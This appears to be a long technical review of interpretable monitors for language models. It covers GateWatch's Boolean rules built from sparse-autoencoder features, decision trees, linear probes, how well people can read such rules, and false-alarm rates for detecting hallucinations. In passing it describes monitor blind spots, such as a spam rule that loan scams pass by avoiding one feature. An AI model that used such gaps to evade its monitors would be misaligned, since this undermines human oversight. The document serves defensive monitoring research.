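An SAE feature's activity depends on a weighted sum of all the numbers in a hidden state, and the feature fires when its activity exceeds a threshold. Each feature is therefore much like a linear probe that the SAE learned without labels. This removes the main obstacle for a tree on hidden states, because one test can now measure the hidden state along a direction instead of a single coordinate. However, the SAE may not have learned a direction that suits the task.

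GateWatch writes a monitor as a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each take two yes/no inputs and return one yes/no output. An AND gate returns yes if both inputs are yes, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. NOT reverses a value and does not count towards the circuit's size.

Take an invented spam monitor with three features: b₁ fires on prizes, b₂ on loans and b₃ on the recipient's name. It flags a message when

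(b₁ OR b₂) AND NOT b₃

This circuit has two gates. A decision tree for the same rule tests b₃ first and passes the message if that feature fires. Otherwise, it tests b₁ and flags the message if b₁ fires. If b₁ doesn't fire, the tree tests b₂, flagging the message if b₂ fires and passing it if not. The tree has three tests and four leaves. A weighted sum can also express the rule by flagging the message when 2b₁ + 2b₂ − 4b₃ is at least 1.

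A developer can turn any tree over yes/no features into a circuit by joining the tests on each flagged path with AND, then joining those paths with OR. A developer can also turn a circuit into a tree, but the tree may be much larger. For example, five XOR gates can combine six features into a rule that flags a text when an odd number of them fire. A tree for that rule has to test all six features on every path, which takes 64 leaves.

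A weighted sum cannot express even an XOR of two features. With neither feature present, the sum is 0, so the threshold must be above 0. Each feature alone must reach the threshold, so the two together exceed it, but XOR requires a "no" when both are present.

Many of GateWatch's rules are much simpler than this. One separates human-resources tickets from IT tickets with a single OR gate on two features, one from layer 9 and one from layer 41. It classifies 72.7% of the test tickets correctly, compared with 62.0% for the SAE probe.

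### From two million candidates to a few gates

The experiments use Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, and published SAEs with 16,384 features per layer. For each text, GateWatch records three yes/no values per feature: whether it fires at the last token, whether it fires anywhere, and whether it fires at least twice. That gives 42 × 16,384 × 3, or about 2.1 million, candidate inputs.

The "anywhere" value helps with features that fire rarely. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse this case by assuming that a feature fires independently at each token with probability p. It then fires somewhere in a text of T tokens with probability

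1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

Suppose a feature fires on each token independently, with probability 0.4% in wrong answers and 0.1% in correct ones. At the last token, the difference is 0.3 percentage points. Over 100 tokens, the feature fires at least once in 33.0% of wrong answers and 9.5% of correct ones, a difference of 23.5 points. Over 2,000 tokens, it fires at least once in nearly all wrong answers but also in 86% of correct ones, and the difference shrinks to about 13.5 points. A monitor that checks whether the feature fires anywhere in the text may therefore behave differently on long texts.

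GateWatch ranks the candidates by firing asymmetry:

r = |P(fires | positive example) − P(fires | negative example)|

In the 100-token example, r is 0.235. When the two classes are the same size, as in GateWatch's training data, a monitor with this single test classifies (1 + r)/2 of the training examples correctly, or about 62% here. The ranking therefore matches a ranking of one-test trees by accuracy.

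Ranking features by asymmetry overlooks those that are useful only in combination. If a label is the XOR of two independent features that each fire in half of the texts, each feature fires equally often in both classes and has an asymmetry of 0. GateWatch would discard both before building a circuit. A greedy tree has the same problem because neither feature gives any information gain at the root. Spanioli and David acknowledge that their ranking may favour AND and OR rules. The ranking also ignores overlap between features, so several top-ranked features may be versions of the same signal.

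GateWatch keeps the K highest-ranked inputs and builds rules from them with three techniques.

**Compile** starts with logistic regression, rounds its weights to whole numbers and passes the result to chip-design software. Because the weights are fixed and the inputs are yes/no values, the software can convert the weighted sum into logic gates without changing any verdict. The circuit is usually enormous, so GateWatch then prunes it. It tries replacing each gate's output with yes, no or one of the gate's own inputs, and keeps the replacements that reduce accuracy the least on validation data. One replacement can make a whole branch redundant, and in an example from the paper, changing one gate shrinks a circuit from seven gates to one.

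**Search** uses symbolic regression, which tries and varies many formulas and favours short ones that fit the data. The only operators allowed in the formulas are AND, OR, XOR and NOT.

The **training** step uses gradient descent, as HADEMIF does for its tree. Two yes/no inputs can be combined by 16 possible logic gates, and each node begins as a weighted mixture of all of them. After training, GateWatch keeps only the gate with the largest weight in each node, which can change the node's output. For example, a node that is 60% AND and 40% OR outputs 0.4 when it gets one yes and one no, but outputs 0 once only AND is kept.

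In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) call the resulting drop in accuracy the discretization gap. They reduced it by 98% in image classifiers by adding random noise to the choice of gates during training. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) proposes choosing gates by their predicted effect on the task. GateWatch penalises mixed gates and disagreement between the soft and hard outputs. Its reported accuracy is that of the hard circuit, so the printed rule is the complete monitor, unlike with HADEMIF's soft tree.

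For most tasks, Spanioli and David build rules of at most five or ten gates from 924 examples and use another 100 as validation data to choose K and the final rule. An accuracy of 80% on 100 examples has a standard error of 4 points, so the choice between similarly accurate rules is partly luck. Choosing K with the test labels instead would have raised the average for Search at five gates from 80.49% to 81.70%, which gives an idea of the gain that better validation data might bring.

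Search scored highest on average, ahead of Compile (78.48%) and Train (78.42%). Choosing the best of the three techniques for each task would have raised the average to only about 80.9%. Allowing ten gates instead of five raised Search's average by 0.28 points.

### Accuracy with unequal and equal access

The 24 tasks are a sample of the 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, and the competing probes come from the same study. The SAE probe is a logistic regression that can use all the features of layer 20, although it uses only 265 on average. The best activation probe for each task is the one of five hidden-state classifiers that did best on validation data. All the rules in the table come from Search and have at most five gates.

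| Monitor | What it reads | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best activation probe | layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
| Logistic regression on the hidden state | layer 20, last token | 83.76% |
| XGBoost on the hidden state | layer 20, last token | 82.11% |
| SAE probe | layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| GateWatch rule | all layers, all tokens | 80.49% |
| GateWatch rule | all layers, last token | 78.54% |
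| GateWatch rule | layer 20, last token | 74.02% |

The rules that read every layer and token use 3.8 features and 3.5 gates on average. They trail the SAE probe by 1.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 points behind to 1.3 points ahead. Because the interval includes both zero and a 3-point loss, the data do not establish that the SAE probe is better or that the two are equal.

This comparison of complete systems is not matched, because the rules can use evidence that the probes never receive. Only 2.7% of the selected features come from layer 20, and 61% record whether a feature fires anywhere or at least twice. When Spanioli and David restricted the rules to layer 20 and the last token, accuracy fell to 74.02%, which is 7.64 points below the SAE probe and nearly 10 points below the best activation probe. The rules then matched or beat the SAE probe on only one of 24 tasks.

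The table also compares boosted trees with a linear probe on the same hidden states. XGBoost was 1.65 points less accurate than logistic regression.

An earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), had a similar imbalance. It reported that yes/no SAE features pooled over all tokens beat hidden-state probes that used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling over tokens raised the share of tasks won by SAE probes from 2.2% to 19.6%, but that the share fell to 8.7% when the competing probes could also use every token. The activation probes in the table might also improve if they could use every token.

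### The cost of reading every layer

Unequal access would matter less if the rules could read the whole model with little compute and other monitors could not. Spanioli and David tested this by running 1,000 monitors simultaneously alongside Gemma 2 9B on one graphics card. As the language model finishes each layer, GateWatch computes only the features its rules need and keeps a few bits per feature instead of hidden states. A rule with at most five gates has at most six inputs, so GateWatch can store all of the rule's outputs in a 64-bit table.

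The table compares monitors that read all layers and tokens. Throughput is relative to the model running without monitors. The last column gives the increase in the 99th percentile of time per output token at eight requests per second. This percentile is a measure of the slowest responses.

| 1,000 monitors | Weights | Throughput kept | Increase in slow token times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GateWatch rules | 27 MiB | 97.1% | 5.5% |
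| Linear probes | 287 MiB | 95.8% | 8.4% |
| MLPs | 4,594 MiB | 81.3% | 23.7% |
| SAE probes, selected features only | 1,541 MiB | 66.1% | 95.5% |

The rules add much less computational overhead than MLPs and SAE probes, but only slightly less than linear probes. The linear probes in this row use the same layer-by-layer method and average over the tokens. Storing the hidden states first would have cut their throughput to 85.1%. Most of the 1,000 rules were synthetic copies, and the competing probes had random weights, so the test measures overhead and not accuracy.

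Spanioli and David also report that a rule needs 4,380 times less memory than an SAE probe. That figure assumes the probe loads its entire encoder. If the probe loaded only its 265 selected features, the ratio would be 71. A linear probe on a single layer is smaller than either. In the serving test, 1,000 linear probes took 6.8 MiB, compared with 26 MiB for the rules, because every feature in a rule needs its own 3,584 weights.

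Linear probes are the natural comparison for the rules because they can use all the layers and tokens with little extra computation. Spanioli and David did not train any probes with that access, so we can't tell from their results how far the rules would fall behind such probes.

### The same features, four other classifiers

To test whether the logical form itself lowers accuracy, Spanioli and David trained four other classifiers on the same features that each five-gate Search rule selected. Logistic regression, XGBoost, an MLP and a decision tree scored between 80.39% and 80.61%, compared with 80.49% for the rules.

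With so few features, a near tie is almost inevitable. Four yes/no features allow only 16 different inputs, so any classifier amounts to a list of 16 outputs, and an MLP can't learn anything beyond that list. Logistic regression cannot express XOR, yet it did as well as the others, so classification with the selected features seems to require few interactions of that kind.

On the features that Compile and Train selected, the other classifiers scored 0.5 to 1.2 points higher than the circuits. For example, a decision tree on Compile's features scored 79.25%, and the pruned circuit scored 78.48%. Pruning and the change to hard gates therefore seem to lower accuracy slightly, by much less than the 7.64 points that separate the rules from the SAE probe at equal access.

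Compile's unpruned circuits suggest what accounts for the gap between the SAE probe and the Search rules. They read only layer 20 and the last token, use up to 256 yes/no features and score 79.17%, 2.49 points below the probe. They are pure logic, but with 6,157 gates on average they are no easier to read than a neural network. The five-gate Search rules score another 5.15 points lower, about two thirds of the gap. The other third reflects several changes together, including the loss of each feature's strength, the rounding of weights and a different selection method.

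An important limit of the control is that the other classifiers had to use features chosen for a Boolean rule. A tree or a short weighted sum might do better if it picked its own four features from the 2.1 million candidates. Spanioli and David say they did not test this. Their result supports the claim that a small tree and a small circuit are interchangeable once the inputs are fixed, but it does not identify the best way to choose those inputs.

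### When selection makes two texts identical

Dropping features can make accurate classification impossible. In an example from the paper, two prompts have opposite labels and the following values on the eight highest-ranked features:

| | Eight features | First four features |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a positive label | 01010011 | 0101 |
| Prompt with a negative label | 01010000 | 0101 |

With eight features, a classifier can separate the prompts by the last two values. If only four features are kept, both prompts become 0101, so any classifier, whether a circuit, a tree or a neural network, must classify them the same way and will get one wrong.

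The best possible accuracy on a dataset of N examples is therefore

(1/N) Σ max(n₀, n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of negative and positive examples that share a pattern, and the sum runs over all patterns. If 30 positive and 20 negative prompts share the pattern 0101, the best verdict is right for 30 of them and wrong for 20.

Adding features reduces these collisions but makes it more likely that a test example has a pattern that never occurred in training. On a task about recognising sadness in tweets, 95% of the examples had a pattern that occurred with both labels when GateWatch kept eight features. With 128 features, the share fell to 0.2%, but only about 7% of the test examples had a pattern seen in training. A classifier has to generalise to the rest, and with 924 training examples it can easily learn the wrong rule. A rule that uses few features can still beat a probe, as it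 did on this task, where the five-gate rule scored 68.1% and the best activation probe 63.2%.

Developers can also choose the concepts themselves instead of selecting them automatically. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) define concepts such as "making a threat" and collect hundreds of example sentences for each. They train a neural classifier to detect the concepts in the model's activations, and people then write the rules. One rule triggers a refusal if the model is creating content and the text tells someone to click a link, grant access or give personal information. This approach works when people can list in advance the concepts that make up the unwanted output, which seems harder to do for a false date.

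### Topics are easier than relations

GateWatch's results differ sharply between content tasks and relational tasks. In the 13 content tasks, such as recognising spam or sentiment, the label depends mainly on which concepts occur in the text. In the 11 relational tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the label depends on how parts of the text relate to each other or to the facts. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between the five-gate Search rules and the SAE probe. The equal-access averages are calculated from the published scores for each task.

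| | Rules read all layers and tokens | Rules read layer 20, last token |
|---|---|---|
| Content tasks | +2.57 | −4.3 |
| Relational tasks | −5.58 | −11.6 |

The rules' lead on content tasks depends on their extra access, and they fall behind the probe when restricted to the same layer and token. The lead also depends heavily on two tasks, the support tickets and the sad tweets, without which it averages 0.8 points. On another task the rules win, detecting AI-generated text, the rule's 98.8% accuracy is no better than always predicting the majority class, which makes up 98.8% of the test texts.

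Detecting a factual error requires checking how concepts relate, so a short rule that only tests whether a few concepts are present may miss it. For example, "July 16, 1969" and "July 20, 1969" probably activate many of the same features, such as ones for dates and for the Moon landing, but only the second is the date of the landing.

Two of the 24 tasks involve judging whether an answer is correct, and the rule came much closer to the SAE probe on one than on the other. On TruthQA, which uses the TruthfulQA questions, the rule scored 72.7% and the probe 86.9%, a gap of 14.1 points. That is a difference of 14 answers on a test set of only 99, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. On SciQ, which has 3,975 test examples, the rule scored 89.9%, 1.3 points behind the probe. With equal access, the gaps were 23.2 points on TruthQA and 10.2 on SciQ.

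All 24 tasks are static text classification, in which Gemma reads an existing text and the monitor predicts the text's label. The results therefore do not measure how well a rule would catch errors in the model's own answers. The difference matters because the mean-shift direction failed on generated answers.

Xiong and colleagues tested their detector, RAGLens, in a setting closer to real monitoring. They used answers that Llama 2 had written from supplied documents, with human labels for unsupported statements. RAGLens takes each SAE feature's highest activity over the answer, selects the most informative features, passes each through its own learned curve and adds the results. On the RAGTruth answers from the 7B model, it reached an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.746 for the best competing detector. It also did better than an MLP or XGBoost on SAE features.

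SAE features can therefore help detect a mismatch between an answer and its source, and a readable way of combining them can be as accurate as a neural network. But RAGLens keeps the strength of each feature, which GateWatch discards, and is not limited to five gates. Testing GateWatch on the same answers would show how much of this accuracy remains when a rule uses four yes/no features.

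## What does a readable rule give a human reviewer?

A readable rule mainly helps the people who build and maintain a monitor, because they can predict where it will fail and correct a misplaced threshold. The rule is less useful to a reviewer deciding whether one flagged answer is true, because it describes measurements of the answer and not the facts. Readability doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In several experiments, people who could see how a model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

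### Explaining one flag

Without its test on mean log-probability, the invented tree from the first section has two tests left. It flags an answer if consistency is below 0.5 or the margin is below 0.2.

Suppose a language model answers that Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on 16 July 1969. The repeated answers agree, but the margin is 0.1. The path is

consistency at least 0.5 AND margin below 0.2 → flag

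This is what the tree computed, but with a margin of 0.1, it would flag the answer whatever its consistency. A reviewer could easily think, wrongly, that the agreement between the answers contributed to the flag. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, call such a path explanation-redundant. They compare it with a PI-explanation (short for prime implicant), a set of conditions that guarantees the verdict but stops guaranteeing it if any one is removed. Here, the PI-explanation is the narrow margin alone.

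Making the tree smaller would not help, because no smaller tree gives the same verdicts. The problem can also be much worse in larger trees. For example, a tree might check for ten warning signs one after another and flag an answer that shows any of them. An answer that shows only the last sign then gets a path with ten conditions, nine of which are the absence of the other signs and don't matter to the verdict.

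*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that trees of minimal size can have any amount of this redundancy. It also finds redundant paths in textbook examples and in provably optimal sparse trees, the kind that Rudin recommends.

Software can shorten a path by going through its conditions one at a time and dropping each one if the remaining conditions still lead only to leaves with the same verdict. A monitor could then show the reviewer only "margin below 0.2". If the leaves also hold estimated risks, the dropped conditions may still affect those estimates.

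A readable rule explains the monitor's decision, but it doesn't identify the false claim or why the language model made the error. If the answer continues "with Buzz Aldrin, while Michael Collins stayed in orbit", a margin averaged over the whole answer doesn't show that the date is wrong. A developer could instead use the smallest margin and record the token where it occurs, which might be "16". That improvement comes from the signal rather than the readable rule, so a neural detector that scores each token could offer the same help.

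### Auditing the whole rule

A readable rule can help an auditor predict how a monitor will behave on cases nobody has tried yet. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from apartment pricing. The researchers' linear model of New York apartment prices added $350,000 for every bathroom. They could see from that number that the model would overprice a small apartment with many bathrooms, so they invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test people's judgement. They note that this analysis would have been harder with a black box.

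One of GateWatch's rules detects spam with 96.8% accuracy using five SAE features, including one described as promotional offers for insurance and another as online lending. According to Spanioli and David, the rule also requires a feature related to handling media. An auditor can conclude that a loan scam will always pass if it doesn't activate the media feature, and can then write loan scams to see how often this happens. An auditor could not spot such a gap at a glance in a weighted sum of hundreds of features.

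This kind of audit works only if someone can read the whole rule, which is unrealistic for a tree like D3T with 5,120 possible leaves. The audit also applies only to the tree the auditor read, because a small change in the training data can produce a different one.

Suppose entropy separates the 200 invented answers almost as well as consistency does. The low-consistency and high-entropy groups each have 90 answers, of which 72 and 71 are wrong, respectively. Consistency gives the better split, so it becomes the root. Then an annotator decides that two answers labelled wrong were right after all. Both have low consistency and low entropy, so the number of wrong answers drops to 70 in the low-consistency group and stays at 71 in the high-entropy group. Entropy now becomes the root. All the later tests may change too, because the software now chooses them for different groups of answers.

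Two labels are 1% of this training set, and automatic labels based on word overlap can easily have a higher error rate. The two trees may be almost equally accurate and agree on most answers, and the path to a flag still correctly describes whichever tree is in use. But auditors have to start again after each retraining, and a developer cannot conclude from one tree that the signal at its root is the best sign of a hallucination.

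### Finding a shortcut in the training data

A monitor can score well by exploiting an accidental pattern in its training data. For example, the NQ-Open tree isolated the "Q:" answers. Two of its thresholds were oddly close together, which gave a reviewer reason to look at the answers between them.

GateWatch's rule for CoLA, the grammar task, raises a similar suspicion. The rule is 80.0% accurate and uses three features. One feature's description mentions growth, financial performance and scientific findings, and another feature is described as responding to legal terms and evidence. Neither is obviously related to grammar. The rule may have learned that sentences on some topics are more often grammatical in this dataset, or the descriptions may be wrong.

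A developer can't determine from the rule alone whether its features detect grammar, but the rule shows which features to investigate. For example, the developer could write grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same sentence and check whether the features respond differently. If they don't, they are not detecting grammar.

Spanioli and David say that readable rules reveal shortcuts that are hard to find in dense probes, but they do not identify a shortcut in the example rules they discuss. A developer can also find shortcuts without a readable rule, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with the linear probe that relied on punctuation.

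One of a tree's inputs can also contain a hidden shortcut. If the training questions that contain unusual names happen to have more wrong answers, a test on mean log-probability may partly be a test for unusual names, and a reviewer could not tell this from the printed threshold.

### Correcting a threshold by hand

Suppose the consistency signal in the invented tree is the share of pairs of answers that agree. With three answers, this share can only be 0, 0.33 or 1. With the threshold of 0.5, the tree therefore flags the answer unless all three agree.

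The developer later generates five answers instead of three. If four agree and one differs, six of the ten pairs agree, and the consistency is 0.6. This answer would now pass the old threshold and go on to the margin test, although the original rule flagged every disagreement. Anyone who understands the rule can restore its meaning by raising the threshold to 0.8. A neural network trained on the same signals has no single adjustable number with this meaning.

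The developer still needs to test the edited tree on labelled answers, because the error rates stored in the leaves describe the groups created by the old thresholds and the old signal. Moving a threshold near the root also sends some answers to a different branch, where the tree may apply different tests.

Thresholds are harder to correct when the inputs have been rescaled. A common method subtracts the smallest training value and divides by the range. If the lengths of a model's logit vectors run from 400 to 800 in the training data, a rescaled threshold of 0.25 corresponds to a length of 500. If the training data also includes one unusual answer whose logit vector has a length of 2,000, the same threshold corresponds to 800.

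Software can print thresholds of this kind in their original units without changing any verdict. The original units may still not be enough, since few reviewers know whether 500 is a large or small length for a logit vector. Zhou and colleagues, who use this length as a signal, say that a larger one typically indicates more confidence. A short note explaining this would probably help a reviewer more than the number.

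### When one tree becomes a forest

A forest of 300 trees with ten conditions on each path uses 3,000 conditions to judge one answer, which is too many for anyone to audit by reading. Correcting a threshold by hand is also impractical, because the same signal may have hundreds of different thresholds.

A reviewer can still explain one flag and look for shortcuts to some extent with TreeSHAP, an algorithm that divides a tree's or forest's output among its input signals. For each signal, TreeSHAP measures how much the estimated risk changes when the signal's value becomes known. This change depends on which other signals are already known, so TreeSHAP averages it over every order in which the signals could become known. In one common version, when a tree splits on an unknown signal, the calculation follows both branches and weights them by the number of training answers in each.

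The table applies this to the Moon answer, with high consistency and a narrow margin.

| Known signals | Estimated probability of error |
|---|---|
| none | 50.0% |
| consistency | 25.5% |
| margin | 69.0% |
| consistency and margin | 60.0% |

Learning the consistency lowers the risk by 24.5 percentage points if it comes first and by 9 if it comes after the margin, an average of about 16.8. Learning the margin raises the risk by 19 points if it comes first and by 34.5 if it comes after the consistency, an average of about 26.8. Adding these two average changes to the starting 50% gives the tree's estimate of 60%.

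For this answer, the attributions show that the agreement between the answers counted against the flag, whereas the path only lists it as a condition. But they omit the threshold of 0.2, so the reviewer can't tell from them how wide the margin would have to be for the answer to pass. They also don't show that the tree uses the margin only when consistency is high.

For a random forest, the software averages the attributions over all the trees, so the reviewer gets one number per signal however many trees there are. A developer can also compare attributions across thousands of answers. If answer length often contributes a lot to the score when it should be irrelevant, the forest may have learned a shortcut. A plot of the attributions against a signal's values could also reveal a narrow band like the one on NQ-Open.

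TreeSHAP recovers the direction and size of each signal's contribution, but not the rule. For boosted trees, these contributions are usually changes in log-odds, which a reviewer can't read as percentage points. TreeSHAP's contributions also depend on how the algorithm handles unknown signals, especially when signals such as entropy and margin are correlated.

### A readable rule needs readable inputs

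QNLI, one of GateWatch's 24 tasks, asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Spanioli and David publish the descriptions of the five features in a rule for this task from an earlier run:

- technological or scientific processes, particularly calculations and functions
- intellectual property and its management
- phrases indicating social awareness or activism
- crisis and emergency terminology
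- punctuation and formatting markers

None of these descriptions mentions a relation between a question and a sentence. A reviewer could follow every gate in the circuit and still not understand why crisis terminology would help decide whether the sentence answers the question.

The descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features. Spanioli and David acknowledge that they are machine-generated, sometimes vague and occasionally wrong, so people may misinterpret even an exact rule. GateWatch adds the descriptions after it has built the rule, so a high test score is not evidence that they are right.

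Wrong descriptions of features can undermine all four uses of a readable rule. An auditor who relies on them can predict failures that never happen. A developer who sees a feature described as "activism" might remove it as a political bias, although it may respond to something useful about how questions are phrased. Checking the feature against new sentences before changing the rule would reduce this risk.

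Another way to get readable inputs is to write the tests in ordinary language. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) builds a decision tree in which every test is a yes/no question about a text that a language model answers. The software starts each node with a generic question and splits the training texts by the answers. A language model then looks for features that distinguish the correctly sorted texts from the incorrectly sorted ones, and rewrites the question. After up to 20 rounds, the software keeps the question whose split has the lowest Gini impurity.

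One task was to detect tuberculosis from patients' descriptions of their symptoms. The question-based tree was 82.3% accurate when GPT-4.1 Mini answered the questions, compared with 78.8% for an ordinary greedy tree on word frequencies. Averaged over four language models, however, the question-based tree was only 72.8% accurate. On prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules, it averaged 93.4%, compared with 92.8% for the greedy tree.

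Grari and colleagues contrast their questions with a rule such as "nasal ≤ 0.238", in which 0.238 is a statistical weight for the word "nasal". With a question such as "Is the patient coughing blood?", a reviewer can check the answer in the text and dispute it if it is wrong.

A readable rule also lets an auditor compare the tree with medical knowledge. Of the seven symptoms the trees used, five appear in established medical sources. The trees left out four others that the sources list, including chest pain and loss of appetite.

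Grari and colleagues acknowledge that the language model answering the questions can make mistakes. Readable questions have a more basic problem with factual errors. "Does the answer contain a date?" is easy to check but doesn't establish whether the date is right. "Is the date correct?" addresses the error directly, but another language model then has to solve the original problem of judging whether the date is right.

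### Experiments with human readers

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw the same apartments. A control group had no model, and everyone else got the same predictions. The model had either two or eight inputs, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its output.

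People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely than people who had the eight-input black box. Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model's price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high, and people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to it than people who didn't.

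The second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of transparency did not appear. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, but only among those who weren't warned about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who were warned made better estimates, and seeing the coefficients made no significant difference to them.

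Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual details of the apartment. A reviewer could similarly concentrate on thresholds and overlook an obvious oddity in the answer. Their results suggest two simple precautions: warning reviewers when a case is unusual, and asking for their judgement before showing them the model's.

This is only indirect evidence about trees. The participants were not experts, and a path with two conditions contains less information than eight coefficients. The researchers say that decision trees, rule lists and expert users might give different results.

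Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied rules more directly in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long over any question. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited fictional aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They then worked out the rule's recommendation, checked a given recommendation, or decided if changing one fact would affect whether a recommendation was right.

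Each additional line in a rule added about one second to the response time. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds, so going from one concept to five added more than 20 seconds. Repeating the same conditions in several lines had little effect. The researchers were surprised that people responded faster when a concept was spelled out inside a line than when it had its own name and definition.

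None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. The type of question mattered more. People were less accurate when they had to work out the effect of a changed fact, which a developer also has to do when correcting a threshold by hand.

These results suggest that the number of tests in a monitor's rule is a poor measure of how hard the rule is to read. A reviewer may understand four tests on familiar signals faster than two tests on unfamiliar SAE features. *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, a 2016 study, likewise warns that equating simplicity with comprehensibility can produce trees too simple to be accurate or comprehensible.

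The layout of a rule may also matter. Huysmans and colleagues compared formats in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). According to Lage and colleagues' summary, people judging credit applications preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them than with the other formats. Lage and colleagues also mention a 1992 study of games in which people preferred trees to tables, so the best format may depend on the task.

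A decision table lists every combination of conditions with its verdict. The table for the two-test tree would have four rows, and a reader would see immediately that an answer passes only if both its consistency and its margin are high. The number of rows doubles with each added yes/no condition, so a rule with six conditions would need 64 rows.

These experiments involved apartments, aliens and credit applications, and none tested a monitor for a language model. Spanioli and David say they have not tested whether practitioners can understand and use GateWatch's rules more reliably than a list of a linear probe's largest weights. Grari and colleagues measure the length of the paths and questions and do their own inspection of the trees, but their main experiments include no outside readers.

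### A rule or the evidence?

A reviewer who has to check "16 July 1969" probably needs a source more than a rule. Highlighting the date would show what to check, and a mission record with the dates of the launch and the first steps would show whether it is correct. From the rule, the reviewer learns only that the margin is narrow. In the invented training data, 12 of the 30 answers in that leaf were correct, so even with a perfectly clear rule, the reviewer still has to find out whether this answer is correct.

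Retrieved evidence and highlighting also have weaknesses. A search may return the wrong passage or nothing, and a reviewer who sees one highlighted phrase may overlook an error elsewhere in the answer. Neither method does much to help a developer repair the monitor.

Suppose a user reports a false date that the monitor missed. The answer's path through the tree shows a consistency of 1 and a margin of 0.6. To flag this answer, the developer would have to raise the margin threshold above 0.6, which would probably flag many correct answers too. This suggests that the monitor needs a new signal. A retrieved document would prove that the date was wrong but would not show why the monitor passed it.

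Some signals can provide useful evidence themselves. The monitor could display the three answers (16 July, 20 July and 20 July) instead of "consistency 0.33". The reviewer would see at once that the date is in doubt, regardless of whether the classifier was a tree or a neural network.

However, showing the reviewer everything could lead them to rely on the monitor too much. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision-support systems by Bussone and colleagues, in which overly detailed explanations increased both trust and over-reliance. Short or absent explanations prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, though they did not test this. In a monitor, that would mean showing the doubtful words and any evidence first, and the rule only on request.

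## Does equal accuracy on a test set make a tree an equally good monitor?

Equal accuracy on a test set does not necessarily make a tree an equally good monitor. Two monitors with the same test accuracy can raise very different numbers of false alarms in use, because the errors they are meant to detect are often much rarer in practice than in the test data. A small tree also gives its operator only a few alarm thresholds to choose from. Random forests, linear probes and neural detectors have all done badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, so there is no good evidence that trees do better or worse there. A small tree is easier to justify as a filter that needs little compute, placed in front of a stronger classifier, than as the only check.

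### When errors are rare

Suppose a language model gives 10,000 answers and 200 (2%) are wrong. A monitor that catches 80% of errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of correct answers flags 160 wrong answers and 980 correct ones, so only 14% of its 1,140 flags are right.

This problem doesn't show up on a balanced test set, which has equal numbers of wrong and correct answers. The same monitor would be 85% accurate on that set, and 89% of its flags would be right. A more cautious monitor that catches 71% of errors with a 1% false-alarm rate would also be 85% accurate on it. The table shows what each monitor would do with the 10,000 answers.

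| Monitor | Accuracy on balanced data | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, false-alarm rate 10% | 85% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Catches 71%, false-alarm rate 1% | 85% | 142 | 98 | 59% |

The cautious monitor misses 18 more errors but raises 882 fewer false alarms. Accuracy on the realistic mixture is also a poor guide, since a monitor that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. The trees and MLPs that tied on TriviaQA were tested on balanced data, so the tie does not show that they would raise the same number of false alarms.

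AUROC does not depend on the error rate, but it averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, including ones too high to be useful. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. GPT-4o labelled the test texts, half of which were high-stakes. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

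### Few scores, few thresholds

Operators usually control false alarms by moving the alarm threshold. A tree gives every answer in a leaf the same score, so a depth-3 tree has at most eight different scores and at most seven thresholds that flag some answers and pass others. A single Boolean rule, like GateWatch's, returns only yes or no, so its balance between missed errors and false alarms is fixed. A linear probe gives almost every answer a different score, and a large ensemble can produce thousands of different scores.

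The invented four-leaf tree from the first section has three distinct scores, so it has two useful thresholds. Flagging only the highest-risk leaf catches 54% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 6%. Also flagging the two leaves with a 60% risk catches 90% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 30%. On the 10,000 answers, the stricter threshold produces 696 flags and the looser one produces 3,120.

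If reviewers can check only 300 answers, neither threshold fits. Checking a random 300 of the 696 would find about 47 errors. With a continuous score, reviewers could check the 300 highest-scoring answers, which would contain more errors as long as the score ranks answers reasonably well at the top.

### Can a reviewer trust a leaf's percentage?

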